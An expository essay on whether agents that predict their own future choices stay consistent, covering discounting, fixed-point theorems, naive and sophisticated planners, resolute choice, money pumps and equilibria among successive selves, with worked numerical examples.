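# Can an Agent That Predicts Its Own Future Preferences Stay Consistent? Self-Prediction, Recursion and Fixed Points in Decision Procedures

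## What it means for an agent to predict its own decisions and preferences

In economics, philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it knows and wants, such as a person or a chess program. An agent that plans ahead needs to forecast prices, the weather and what other people will do. It also needs to forecast its own behavior, because the best action today often depends on what it will do tomorrow. A self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own present or future actions or preferences. Such a forecast is unusual because the process that makes it may also be the process it predicts, and because the agent may act differently once it has the forecast.

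Suppose it is Monday evening and Ruth has a tax return due at midnight on Wednesday. Each evening she can either file it or leave the job to her future self. Her utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much she likes it, gives filing a value of −95 on Monday, −100 on Tuesday and −120 on Wednesday, when the tax office's website is very slow. Missing the deadline has a utility of −500.

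Like most people, Ruth also cares less about a nuisance the further off it is. The usual way to write this down is the discounted-utility model, which, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount, Paul Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937. At time t the agent values a plan at

U_t = D(0)·u(c_t) + D(1)·u(c_{t+1}) + D(2)·u(c_{t+2}) + …, where D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k.

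Here u(c) is the utility of what happens in a period, D(k) is the weight on utility k periods away, and ρ is the discount rate. Each further period of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor, and economists call this exponential discounting. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum.

Ruth's discount rate in this example is 10 percent a day, which is far too high for a real person but keeps the arithmetic simple. Seen from Monday, filing immediately is worth −95. Waiting is worth −90.9 if she files on Tuesday (100 divided by 1.1), and −99.2 if she waits again and files on Wednesday (120 divided by 1.21). So she should wait if she will file on Tuesday, and otherwise file now. A full answer to her problem is a policy, a rule that specifies what she does after every possible history. One such policy is "Wait on Monday; after that, file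 if the return is still unfiled." It covers an unfiled return on Wednesday, even though anyone following it would have filed on Tuesday.

Tuesday's Ruth does file, because to her filing is worth −100 and waiting −109.1. This agreement does not depend on the particular numbers. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether someone free to reconsider a plan would stick to it even if every forecast of their later desires and means proved right. He showed that when the weight on a date depends on its distance from the present, the person will in general stick to the plan only if the discount rate is constant. Under a constant rate, 1958 matters as much relative to 1957 in 1956 as it does in 1957, so the person would divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether deciding in 1956 or in 1957. Strotz called this the harmony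 case. Weights that depend on the calendar date don't cause inconsistency. For example, someone who especially values champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday will do so whatever date they consider it from.

Frederick and colleagues add that the rate must stay the same from one day's self to the next. If Tuesday's Ruth discounts at 30 percent a day, she too applies a constant rate to every future day, but waiting looks worth −92.3 to her, so she puts the job off. Ruth then has time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that Monday's best plan is no longer best on Tuesday, though she has learned nothing new. If she foresaw this on Monday, she would file at once.

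### A procedure that calls itself

A decision procedure is a rule or program that takes what an agent knows and wants and returns an action. If the action depends on a self-prediction, and the surest way to find out what a procedure returns is to run it, the obvious program looks like this:

```
decide(day):
    forecast = predict_self(day)
    return the best action on that day, given forecast

predict_self(day):
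    return decide(day)
```

The function call decide(Monday) runs predict_self(Monday), which runs decide(Monday) again, and so on, so the computer never reaches the line that picks an action. A real machine would crash once the unfinished calls filled its memory.

The program lacks a base case, which is a case that a recursive procedure answers without calling itself again. Ruth's problem supplies one, because on Wednesday she has no later filing decision to predict:

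```
decide(day):
    if day is Wednesday:
        return the best action on Wednesday
    forecast = predict_self(day + 1)
    return the best action on that day, given forecast
```

Now decide(Monday) depends on Tuesday's decision, which depends on Wednesday's. Wednesday's call immediately returns "file", because −120 is better than −500. Tuesday's call can then return "file", and after that Monday's returns "leave it".

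Adding the Wednesday lines alone would not have fixed the original program, because decide(Monday) calls for a forecast about Monday, and repeating that call never reaches Wednesday. Each call must also move closer to the base case. Predictions of later decisions do this if there is a last decision. If there is none, as for a saver with no known final date, the calls continue forever. When Ruth predicts the decision she is making now, the calls stay at that same decision, and the forecast was supposed to help her settle what she will do tonight.

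*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces this difficulty to the agent being part of its environment. A video game player is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, so the player can compare presses without having to think about the player. An agent inside its environment has no such function, because its own choice is a fact about that environment, and it may learn that fact before it has finished comparing its options. A common way to evaluate an action is to take the probability of each outcome conditional on the action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If Ruth is already certain that she will file tonight, the probability that she leaves it is 0. The formula for what would happen if she left it then gives 0/0, which is undefined, so she can't compare leaving it with filing.

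### Four things that "consistent" can mean

People call an agent consistent for at least four reasons, and each can hold while another fails. The agent may predict itself correctly, carry out its plan, rank the remaining options tomorrow as it ranks them today, or have beliefs about itself that don't contradict each other.

Ruth may resolve on Monday to file on Tuesday, yet correctly predict that she won't. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that for an agent with a good enough model of itself, predicting an action and deciding on it amount to the same thing, so weakness of will should vanish. A commenter objected that someone can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. The author replied that a correct decision algorithm picks the best option by definition. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether Ruth uses such an algorithm.

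A plan can also succeed without agreement between selves. Strotz took his university salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. Even if the Strotz of November would rather have had the money sooner, the plan holds because the payroll office carries it out. Agreement doesn't guarantee success either. Tuesday's Ruth may want to file just as much as Monday's Ruth wanted her to, but if the website is down, both the prediction and the plan fail.

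An agent's beliefs about its own future choices can be consistent and still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first. If she believes every month that next month will be different, her beliefs need not contradict one another, but they are false every month. A prediction can also be correct even though it contradicts the agent's other beliefs. Ruth may believe both that she will file on Tuesday and that she never files anything before the last day, and then file on Tuesday.

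Even all four together do not guarantee a good choice. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten. If the agent is somehow convinced that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, it takes the five, as it predicted and planned. Because it never takes the ten, it never sees evidence that this belief is wrong.

### Fixed points

The question can still have an answer even though the circular program never finishes. The equation x = 1 − x/2 also defines x in terms of itself, and its solution is x = 2/3. A prediction about the present decision can be treated the same way. Let f(x) be what the agent does after predicting x. The prediction is still correct after the agent acts on it exactly when f(x) = x. Such an x is called a fixed point of f.

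An agent that does the opposite of whatever it predicts can never be right if it can only predict yes or no. Let 1 stand for filing tonight and 0 for not filing, so that the agent's action after predicting x is f(x) = 1 − x. Predicting 0 leads to 1, and predicting 1 leads to 0. Now let x be a probability of filing, from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent uses a weighted coin to file with probability 1 − x. The prediction 1/2 is then correct, but in a weaker sense, because the agent knows the odds and still does not know whether it will file.

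Even when such a prediction exists, the agent may not find it by repeated guessing. A natural method is to guess, work out what the agent would do, take that as the next guess, and repeat. If the response to a guess x is 1 − x, starting from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and starting from 0.2 gives guesses that alternate between 0.8 and 0.2. This function has exactly one fixed point on the interval, 1/2, but the guesses never settle on it unless they start there. The existence of a fixed point, its uniqueness and convergence to it are therefore separate questions. Convergence depends on the search method as well as the function. An agent that moved its guess only halfway towards the response would reach 1/2 in one step.

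Three theorems give conditions under which such questions have favourable answers. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function (one without jumps) that takes a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The two-point set {0, 1} is not convex, which is why the contrary agent could lack a fixed point there.

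For a single probability, the fixed-point theorem can be proved with a picture that *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) takes from Herbert Simon. The picture is a square with predictions along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any continuous curve that runs from the left edge to the right and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used the theorem in 1954 to answer Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast must make itself wrong by changing what people do. They showed that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, but not that a forecaster could find it. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) lists as the theorem's weakness that it doesn't guarantee uniqueness or stability.

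*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, readers react, and the true probability becomes p − (3/2)(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10). Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct if published, but only 10 and 90 are stable. A forecast of 55 percent produces a 54 percent chance of a run, and repeated correction lowers it toward 10 percent, while a forecast of 65 percent rises toward 90. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that self-confidence may work similarly, because people put in the work to improve only if they think they can, which makes their belief correct either way.

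Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous response, and an agent that always picks the best action often doesn't have one. Suppose Ruth enjoys surprising herself, so that filing is worth 1 − x to her and not filing is worth x. If the prediction x is below 1/2, she certainly files; if it is above 1/2, she certainly doesn't. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and if her decision rule must pick a single action there, her response curve jumps across the diagonal and no prediction is correct. Kakutani's theorem allows a set of responses to each prediction. It guarantees that some prediction belongs to its own set of responses, on the same kind of domain as Brouwer's, provided that each set is non-empty and convex and that whenever a sequence of predictions and responses to them approaches a limit, the limiting response is a response to the limiting prediction. In Ruth's case that prediction is 1/2,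 where every probability of filing is a best response. But the theorem again guarantees only that such a prediction exists. It doesn't show that Ruth will file with probability 1/2, since any other probability would suit her equally well.

Banach's theorem requires a stronger condition and guarantees all three properties. The function must be a contraction, which means it brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor. On a set with no missing limit points, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying the function leads there from any starting guess. The rule 1 − x is not a contraction because it leaves distances unchanged. A weaker contrarian, with f(x) = 1 − x/2, is one. Starting from 0, the guesses run 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and on towards 2/3. The error halves each time and is below a thousandth after ten rounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar result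 from machine learning. Repeatedly retraining a model on data that the model itself has altered converges to one stable model, if the data depend weakly enough on the model and the training loss is suitably well behaved.

Even then, a predictor may have a reason to report a different probability. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts in a way that rewards honesty, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Under the quadratic score, a standard rule of this kind, the correct prediction of 2/3 for the half-hearted contrarian earns 0.556 on average. An incorrect prediction of 0.625 earns 0.5625, because it raises the true probability to 0.6875, and it is easier to score well on events whose probability is further from 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are contractions whose only fixed point is not the best-scoring report. The predictor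 no longer has this incentive if it treats the odds as given while choosing its report and revises them only afterwards. Any report that is optimal on those terms and leaves the odds unchanged is a fixed point.

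## Predicting a later self with different preferences when there is a last decision

Ruth's tax return has a last filing date, so she can work out what her later selves will do even if their preferences differ from hers. Economists and philosophers have disagreed about how she should use that forecast ever since Strotz posed the problem.

Strotz's result, that a plan stays best as time passes only under a constant discount rate, has a short proof. Let D(k) be the weight on utility k days away. Seen from day t, the weight on day s + 1 relative to day s is D(s + 1 − t)/D(s − t). For someone to choose the same split of spending between those two days whenever they decide, this ratio must stay the same as t advances. The ratio depends only on the distance k = s − t, so D(k + 1)/D(k) must equal the same number δ for every k. With D(0) = 1, this gives exponential discounting, D(k) = δ^k.

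Strotz suspected that most people start life with weights that fall steeply at first and then flatten out. He pointed to the United States Army, which offered volunteers a furlough beginning on the day they enlisted. He thought the offer attracted men who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to start serving immediately.

### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

Economists usually model such a person as a series of selves, each of which controls only what happens on its own date. A naive agent assumes that its later selves will carry out the plan that looks best today. A sophisticated agent predicts its later preferences correctly and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. A precommitted agent makes the first plan binding, for instance by signing a contract or arranging a penalty for breaking it. Strotz thought that people would always prefer to precommit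 if the future were certain, and that they do so less than one might expect because they also want to keep their options open.

The usual model of a bias toward the present is quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U_t = u_t + β(δ·u_{t+1} + δ²·u_{t+2} + δ³·u_{t+3} + …)

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the β-δ model of discounting in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson later applied it to a single person. The factor δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. When the person compares two future days, β applies to both and cancels, but once the earlier day arrives, it applies only to the later one.

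In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the two options feel like 3.5 and 4 hours, so the person prefers April 1. On April 1 they feel like 7 and 4 hours, so the person puts the work off.

### Backward induction

A sophisticated agent can find its policy by starting at the last decision and working back:

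```
for day from the last to the first:
    for each situation that could arise on that day:
        for each available action:
            find what follows, using the policy for later days
        policy[day, situation] = the action this day's self likes best
```

This is Ruth's program run in the opposite order, starting from the base case. It ends if there are finitely many days, situations and actions. If no self is indifferent between its best actions, the answer is also unique. The last self then has one best action in each situation, which determines what the self before it is choosing between, and so on back to the first self.

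The only complication is that the selves disagree about how to weigh the future. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, handle this with two values at each date. Leaving out chance, they are

w_t(a) = u_t(a) + βδ·V_{t+1} and V_t = u_t(a*) + δ·V_{t+1},

where V_{t+1} is the value of the situation that the action leads to, and a* is the action with the highest w_t. The self at date t chooses by w. Earlier selves use V to evaluate what it chooses, without another β, because each of them applies β once to its whole future. Under exponential discounting β is 1 and a single value does both jobs.

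How a later self breaks a tie can change what an earlier self does. Suppose a task takes 3, 4 or 8 units of effort on the first, second or third date, again with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On the second date, doing the task and waiting both feel like 4. On the first date, those same options feel like 2 and 4, so the first self prefers to wait if it predicts that the second self will act, and otherwise prefers to do the task immediately, which feels like 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that an indifferent person acts. Abbring and colleagues add small random shocks to the utilities, so an exact tie has probability zero.

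### When accurate self-prediction helps and when it harms

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known example, a person goes to the cinema every Saturday. The films over the next four weeks are mediocre, good, great and, best of all, one with Johnny Depp, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The person has to miss one of them to write a report. The benefit of the report is the same whenever they write it, so only the value of the film they miss matters. Again β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

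A time-consistent agent, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3. The naive agent compares a cost of 3 now with half of next week's cost of 5, or 2.5, and waits. A week later it compares 5 with half of 8, and waits again. On the third Saturday it compares 8 with half of 13, and waits once more. It then has to write the report on the fourth Saturday and miss the Depp film, at a cost of 13.

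Suppose instead that the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford any others. The time-consistent agent waits for the Depp film. The naive agent plans to do the same and waits for the first two weeks, because it values the later Depp film at 6.5 and the films showing in those weeks at only 3 and 5. On the third Saturday it values the great film at 8, so it uses the coupon then.

The sophisticated agent reasons from the bottom row of this table to the top. The dates in brackets are when it predicts it will act if it waits.

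| Saturday | Report: now | Report: wait | Choice | Coupon: now | Coupon: wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2.5 (date 2) | wait | 3 | 2.5 (date 2) | use it |
| 2 | −5 | −6.5 (date 4) | write | 5 | 4 (date 3) | use it |
| 3 | −8 | −6.5 (date 4) | wait | 8 | 6.5 (date 4) | use it |
| 4 | −13 | none | write | 13 | none | use it |

So it writes the report on the second Saturday, at a cost of 5 instead of the naive agent's 13, but spends the coupon on the mediocre film. Its second self has a reason to write the report because it knows the third self would put the work off. The first self spends the coupon right away because it knows the second self would spend it early too, expecting the same of the third. The naive agent wrongly believes it will keep waiting, and so it holds on to the coupon long enough to see the great film. Even the first Saturday's self would prefer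 that result, which it values at 4 against 3 for the mediocre film.

In this one-task setting, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same β. It can even act before an agent with no bias at all. In their example, someone with β = 1/2 must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, with delayed rewards of 12, 18 and 18 and immediate costs of 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best overall, but Saturday's self would leave the paper until Sunday, since 18/2 − 8 = 1 is less than (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. Friday's self predicts this and writes the paper on Friday, because writing it now is worth 12/2 − 3 = 3 and leaving it until Sunday is worth only 2.5.

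A slight bias can also do great harm if it acts many times. In Sarver's lecture notes *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024), the cost of a task starts at 1.5 and rises by half at each date. With β = 1/2, the agent always prefers waiting one date to acting now, but never prefers waiting two. If there are twenty dates, the sophisticated agent acts at the second, at a cost of 2.25, while the naive agent waits until the last, at a cost of about 3,325. If there are twenty-one, the sophisticated agent acts at the first. It is odd that such a distant deadline affects when the sophisticated agent acts, and Sarver notes that a later model with uncertainty and no deadline gives more intuitive behavior. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when rewards are immediate, the sophisticated agent is the one that can lose heavily from a slight bias, because every extra date moves the expectation of giving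 in one step earlier.

Foresight can help with chores and hurt with treats, but it can also help with treats. Suppose someone must take one treat on each of two dates out of three, and the treat is worth 6 on the first date, 11 on the second and 21 on the third. The naive agent takes the 6, expecting to wait for the 21, but then takes the 11. The sophisticated agent foresees this and skips the 6, so its later selves must take the other two, for a total of 32 instead of 17.

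### Misjudging one's own β

Most people probably know that they procrastinate but underestimate how much. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) calls such a person partially naive. Their true bias is β, but they believe their future bias will be β̂, which is closer to 1. Backward induction with β̂ gives the policy they expect to follow. Each self then chooses its best action under the true β, given that expectation.

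Sarver applies this to the four-date report, with β = 1/2. If β̂ is at least 5/8, the agent behaves like a fully naive one and writes the report on the last Saturday. If β̂ is below 8/13 (about 0.615), it behaves like a sophisticated one and writes the report on the second Saturday. Between these values, it writes the report on the first Saturday, as an unbiased agent would. With β̂ = 0.62, for example, it expects its third self to write the report, because 8 is slightly less than 0.62 × 13, and it expects its second self to leave the work to the third. Waiting would then mean a loss of 8, which feels like 4, so it accepts a loss of 3 now. The forecast is wrong, because the real third self would wait, but it leads to a smaller loss than a correct forecast would. More accurate self-prediction therefore doesn't always improve behavior.

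In any fixed problem with a last date, an agent whose β̂ is close enough to β acts as a sophisticated one would. How close it must be depends on the problem, and any amount of naivety, however small, is too much for some problems. Suppose β is 0.50, β̂ is 0.51 and the cost of a task grows by a factor of 1.98 at each date. The agent prefers to wait, because 0.50 × 1.98 is just under 1, but expects to act at the next date, because 0.51 × 1.98 is just over 1. It makes the same mistake at every date, and after ten delays the cost is more than 900 times what it was.

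Experience may not correct such an agent. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model someone who remembers what they did but not exactly why, and who never revises their view of their own β. A student who goes to more parties than planned concludes that parties are more fun than they really are. This belief makes the student's forecasts more accurate, often perfectly so in a stable environment, but it also leads the student to go to even more parties. The error shows up when circumstances change. A smoker may correctly predict smoking through a stressful period at work but wrongly expect to quit when it ends. Researchers often treat people who forecast their own behavior correctly as sophisticated, but in this model someone who is wrong about their β can pass that test. Heidhues and colleagues argue that their model describes experienced payday-loan borrowers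 better than true sophistication does, partly because those borrowers mispredict how they will respond to a change in incentives.

### Should the later self keep to the plan?

So far each self has done what it prefers at the time. Whether a rational agent must do this is disputed. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, considers someone who can watch television during a coffee break. Beforehand, the person prefers watching one episode to watching none, and none to two. After one episode, the person prefers two to one, and one to none. Later the original preferences return.

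Economists developed sophisticated choice from Strotz's work and Hammond's *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976). A person who chooses this way predicts that watching one episode will lead to watching two, and so watches none. Yet at every moment the person would rather watch one episode than none. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued instead for resolute choice, in which an agent picks the plan it likes best at the outset and carries it out, even if it later prefers something else. Here that means watching one episode and stopping.

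Both kinds of agent can predict themselves correctly. A forecast that someone will watch a second episode is right if their later self acts on its preferences, and wrong if it keeps its resolutions. Backward induction as set out above assumes that the later self acts on its preferences, so its answer, "watch nothing", can't show that resoluteness is irrational. But the resolution helps only if the person will keep it. Someone who breaks it watches two episodes, the result they wanted to avoid.

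McClennen argues that a person's selves at different times can cooperate, because resoluteness leaves each of them better off than sophisticated choice would. David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion by counting an action as rational if the way of deliberating that best serves the agent recommends it. His example was two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. The one whose field ripens first gets help only if he can sincerely promise to return it, so he benefits from being someone who keeps such promises.

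Thoma finds that neither argument works for temptation. The farmer wants the same things throughout, so there is a fixed standard for judging ways of deliberating. The viewer's standard changes along with their preferences, and after the first episode the best way of deliberating is one that allows a second. Gauthier also proposed that a tempted person should act on their preferences about similar future temptations, which often still favor resisting. Thoma objects that the person would most prefer to resist those and make an exception today. On cooperation, Thoma argues that if the earlier and later selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the plan. If they are one person, that person has changed their mind, and people don't normally owe it to themselves to act on preferences they have given up.

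All of this assumes that being rational means acting well by one's current preferences. Thoma suggests dropping that assumption. If the viewer wanted to get the work done all along, and the craving only misrepresented this, then stopping after one episode is rational because it gets the viewer what they want. If the deeper desires changed too, the arguments for resoluteness still fail. They have some force only when a person's desires allow several rankings of the options, because sticking to one ranking can then prevent a result that is worse on all of them. The main question is then which preferences reflect what the person wants, and the earlier ones don't always do so. A woman who resolved to give birth without an epidural may know better what she wants when she asks for one during labor.

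### Can someone exploit an inconsistent agent?

A traditional argument against inconsistent preferences is that they let other people take the agent's money. Suppose someone has booked the eight hours of work for April 15. In February they pay a small fee to move it to April 1, when it will take seven hours. On April 1 they pay another fee to move it back. They have now paid two fees and still have eight hours of work to do on April 15. A sophisticated agent foresees the second switch and declines to pay for the first.

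Not every change in how people discount leads to such reversals. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which the naive and sophisticated plans for spending on a single good coincide and the agent never revises them. But where the plans differ, foresight doesn't always prevent a loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with three dates, immediate rewards, delayed costs and β = 1/2. Acting at the first date brings no reward and a cost of 1, at the second a reward of 5 and a cost of 8, and at the third a reward of 1 and no cost. The third date is better than the first, but the second self would act rather than wait for it, because 5 − 8/2 = 1 is more than the 0.5 it would get by waiting. The first self predicts this and acts immediately, accepting the cost of 1 to avoid it. Someone able to offer the second deal could collect that 1 as a fee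 for not offering it.

Philosophers have mostly discussed exploitation for a different kind of inconsistency, preferences that are cyclical but don't change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this exploitation, called a money pump, with Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. If Alex starts with C and a dealer offers to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C, Alex accepts all three trades and ends up with C again and three dollars less.

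The standard reply is that backward induction stops it. Suppose the dealer leaves as soon as Alex refuses. At the second offer, Alex sees that accepting A leads to C, and prefers to keep B. So Alex pays one dollar for a better computer and makes no more trades.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found that a persistent exploiter can still exploit an agent that foresees its later choices. Suppose the dealer comes back for all three rounds whatever Alex does, each time offering the computer that Alex prefers to the current one. Alex will accept the offer in the last round. In the second round, holding B, Alex can accept A and end up with C, or refuse and end up with A. Alex prefers C to A, so accepting is better. The same reasoning applies whichever computer Alex holds, and in the first round too. Alex therefore makes all three trades and loses three dollars, despite predicting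 each trade correctly.

Rabinowicz doesn't conclude that cyclical preferences are irrational. A resolute Alex could escape the pump by settling on a plan at the start and refusing further trades, at least if some computer is an acceptable choice when all three are available. But Rabinowicz denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action, not to the whole sequence. On that view, each of Alex's trades can be rational even though together they guarantee a loss.

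## When there is no last decision: equilibria among successive selves

Someone deciding whether to smoke or how much to save usually doesn't know of a last decision, like Ruth's on Wednesday, from which backward induction could start.

Suppose a cigarette gives pleasure worth 2 on the day it is smoked and does harm worth 3 the next day, and the smoker has quasi-hyperbolic preferences with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.9. Smoking today is worth 2 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.65, so today's self wants to smoke. But it doesn't want later selves to smoke, because it values a cigarette k days from now at 0.5 × 0.9^k × (2 − 0.9 × 3), or −0.35 × 0.9^k. If there were a known last day, that day's self would smoke. The self before it couldn't change this, so it would smoke too, and so on back to today.

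Without a last day, "always smoke" is still an equilibrium, since a self that expects its successors to smoke whatever it does gains 0.65 by smoking. The policy "Abstain if no earlier self has smoked; otherwise smoke" is also an equilibrium. Under this policy, a self whose predecessors all abstained gets 0 if it abstains too. If it smokes, it gains 0.65 today but loses 3.15 because all its successors then smoke, for a total of −2.5. It therefore abstains, and correctly predicts that the others will.

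Each of these policies is an intrapersonal equilibrium, meaning no momentary self gains by departing from it if later selves follow it, but backward induction never produces the second policy.

### The equilibrium condition

Mathematicians often state the condition for a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward g(i, a) for taking action a in state i, and a probability p(j | i, a) that the next state will be j. The reward and the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything the agent needs to remember, such as whether it has ever smoked, must be part of the state.

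Let π be a policy that picks an action π(i) in each state i. If later selves follow π, today's self, with discount weights D(k), values a future that starts tomorrow in state j at

V^π(j) = E[D(1)·g(X_1, π(X_1)) + D(2)·g(X_2, π(X_2)) + … | X_1 = j],

where X_k is the state k periods from now and E is the average over chance. As Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, set it out, π is an equilibrium if in every state i the action π(i) maximises

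g(i, a) + Σ_j p(j | i, a)·V^π(j)

over all actions a. The policy appears twice here. As a prediction about later selves it determines V^π, and it must also be today's best response to that prediction. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of the function that turns a predicted policy into a best response. Checking the condition requires no last date, but the condition alone doesn't tell anyone how to find a policy that meets it.

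A time-consistent agent faces a similar circle and gets out of it easily. When D(k) = δ^k, the selves agree, so a single function J* can stand for the best value that any of them can reach from each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

J*(i) = max_a [g(i, a) + δ·Σ_j p(j | i, a)·J*(j)].

J* appears on both sides of the equation, but the right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses at J* differ by at most d in every state, then for each action the right-hand sides differ by at most δd, and so do their maxima. By Banach's theorem, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. With δ = 0.9, less than 1 percent of the initial error is left after 44 rounds. Ties can leave the agent with several best policies, but all of them have the same value, so the agent loses nothing if it mispredicts which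 one its later selves will follow.

This argument fails when the selves disagree. The maximum in the Bellman equation assumes that tomorrow's self will choose what today's self wants it to choose. An inconsistent agent has to evaluate what tomorrow's self will actually do, and today's self may be worse off from a change that tomorrow's self regards as an improvement.

### Problems with no equilibrium

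Robert Pollak, and then Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in 1973, recast Strotz's problem as a game among a person's successive selves. Peleg and Yaari also gave an example in which Strotz's approach fails. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) builds on that example to show that "the best plan that I will actually follow" may not exist when there are infinitely many options.

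This can happen even with a last date. Suppose tomorrow's self will invest any inheritance below $100 and gamble away any above it. At exactly $100 it is indifferent and gambles. Today's self wants to pass on as much as possible without it being gambled away. Leaving $99 is better than leaving $98, and $99.90 is better still. If money is infinitely divisible, there is no best amount. If tomorrow's self invested when indifferent, the best amount would be $100. Gul and Pesendorfer replace Strotz's model in such cases with a well-defined approximation that gives the same observable behavior.

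An equilibrium can also be missing because every candidate undermines itself. Bayraktar and colleagues give an example with two states, which can be read as unfit and fit. Time is continuous, and a payoff t ahead is weighted by the average of e^(−t) and e^(−2t). An unfit person can train at any intensity u from 0 to 1. Training lowers their payoff by (7/8)·√u per unit of time and makes them fit at rate u. Because √u rises steeply at first, partial training gives up more payoff per unit of u than full training does, so only 0 or 1 can be best. A fit person always does best to make no effort to stay fit.

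If unfit selves never train, being fit is worth 0.880 more than being unfit. Full training has a disutility of 0.875, so an unfit self should train. But if unfit selves always train, being unfit matters less because it won't last. The advantage of being fit falls to 0.871, so an unfit self should leave the training to its successors. Each self therefore wants to do the opposite of what it predicts the others will do. If unfit selves train at full intensity with a probability of about 0.36, the advantage is exactly 0.875, and no self gains by doing anything else.

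Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, had already found a two-state problem with quasi-hyperbolic discounting that has no equilibrium in unrandomised policies. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states, and rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly enough with the action, some randomised policy is an equilibrium, whatever the shape of the discount function. They also show that a time-consistent agent never needs to randomise, because some unrandomised policy does just as well.

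In other problems the policy must depend on the date, although nothing else in the problem does. *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (2019) describes a person who watches a process move at random among five states and decides when to stop it. Trivial variations aside, no equilibrium treats every date alike, and there are exactly two equilibria, each a time-shifted version of the other. A self could know every fact about its situation and still not know whether to stop, because that depends on which equilibrium its successors are following.

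### Problems with too many equilibria

The abstaining smoker's policy relies on memory, since each self checks whether an earlier one has smoked. Surplus equilibria can remain even when selves respond only to their present circumstances, as Krusell and Smith (2003) found in *Consumption–Savings Decisions with Quasi–Geometric Discounting*. Their saver has quasi-hyperbolic preferences (also called "quasi-geometric") and faces no uncertainty. The saver's preferences and opportunities determine what to do when the horizon is finite, but an infinite horizon allows a continuum of equilibria, even among policies in which spending depends only on current wealth. Two identical people in identical situations could therefore make different decisions, and both could be right about their own future behavior.

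Krusell and Smith construct equilibria with savings rules that jump at certain levels of wealth, and a jump can restrain a self that would like to overspend. Suppose that a saver's successors will keep a fortune of $100,000 intact but will run a slightly smaller one down to $80,000. Today's self has a strong reason not to let the fortune fall below $100,000. Its successors have the same reason, as long as each expects the rule to continue. The saver's tastes need not determine the exact threshold.

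Unlike a partially naive agent, Krusell and Smith's saver can know β exactly, know that its future selves are equally well informed, and still be unable to deduce what they will do. There is a continuum of equilibria, so the saver has to assume that its future selves will follow a particular one, and any such assumption would be correct if all the selves shared it.

One way to choose among equilibria is to solve the problem with a last date, move that date further and further into the future, and keep the policy that the solutions approach. For savers with certain utility functions, this leaves a single answer. For the smoker, the result is "always smoke", which is the worse of the two policies for every self. It also isn't obvious why someone with no last date should reason as if there were one.

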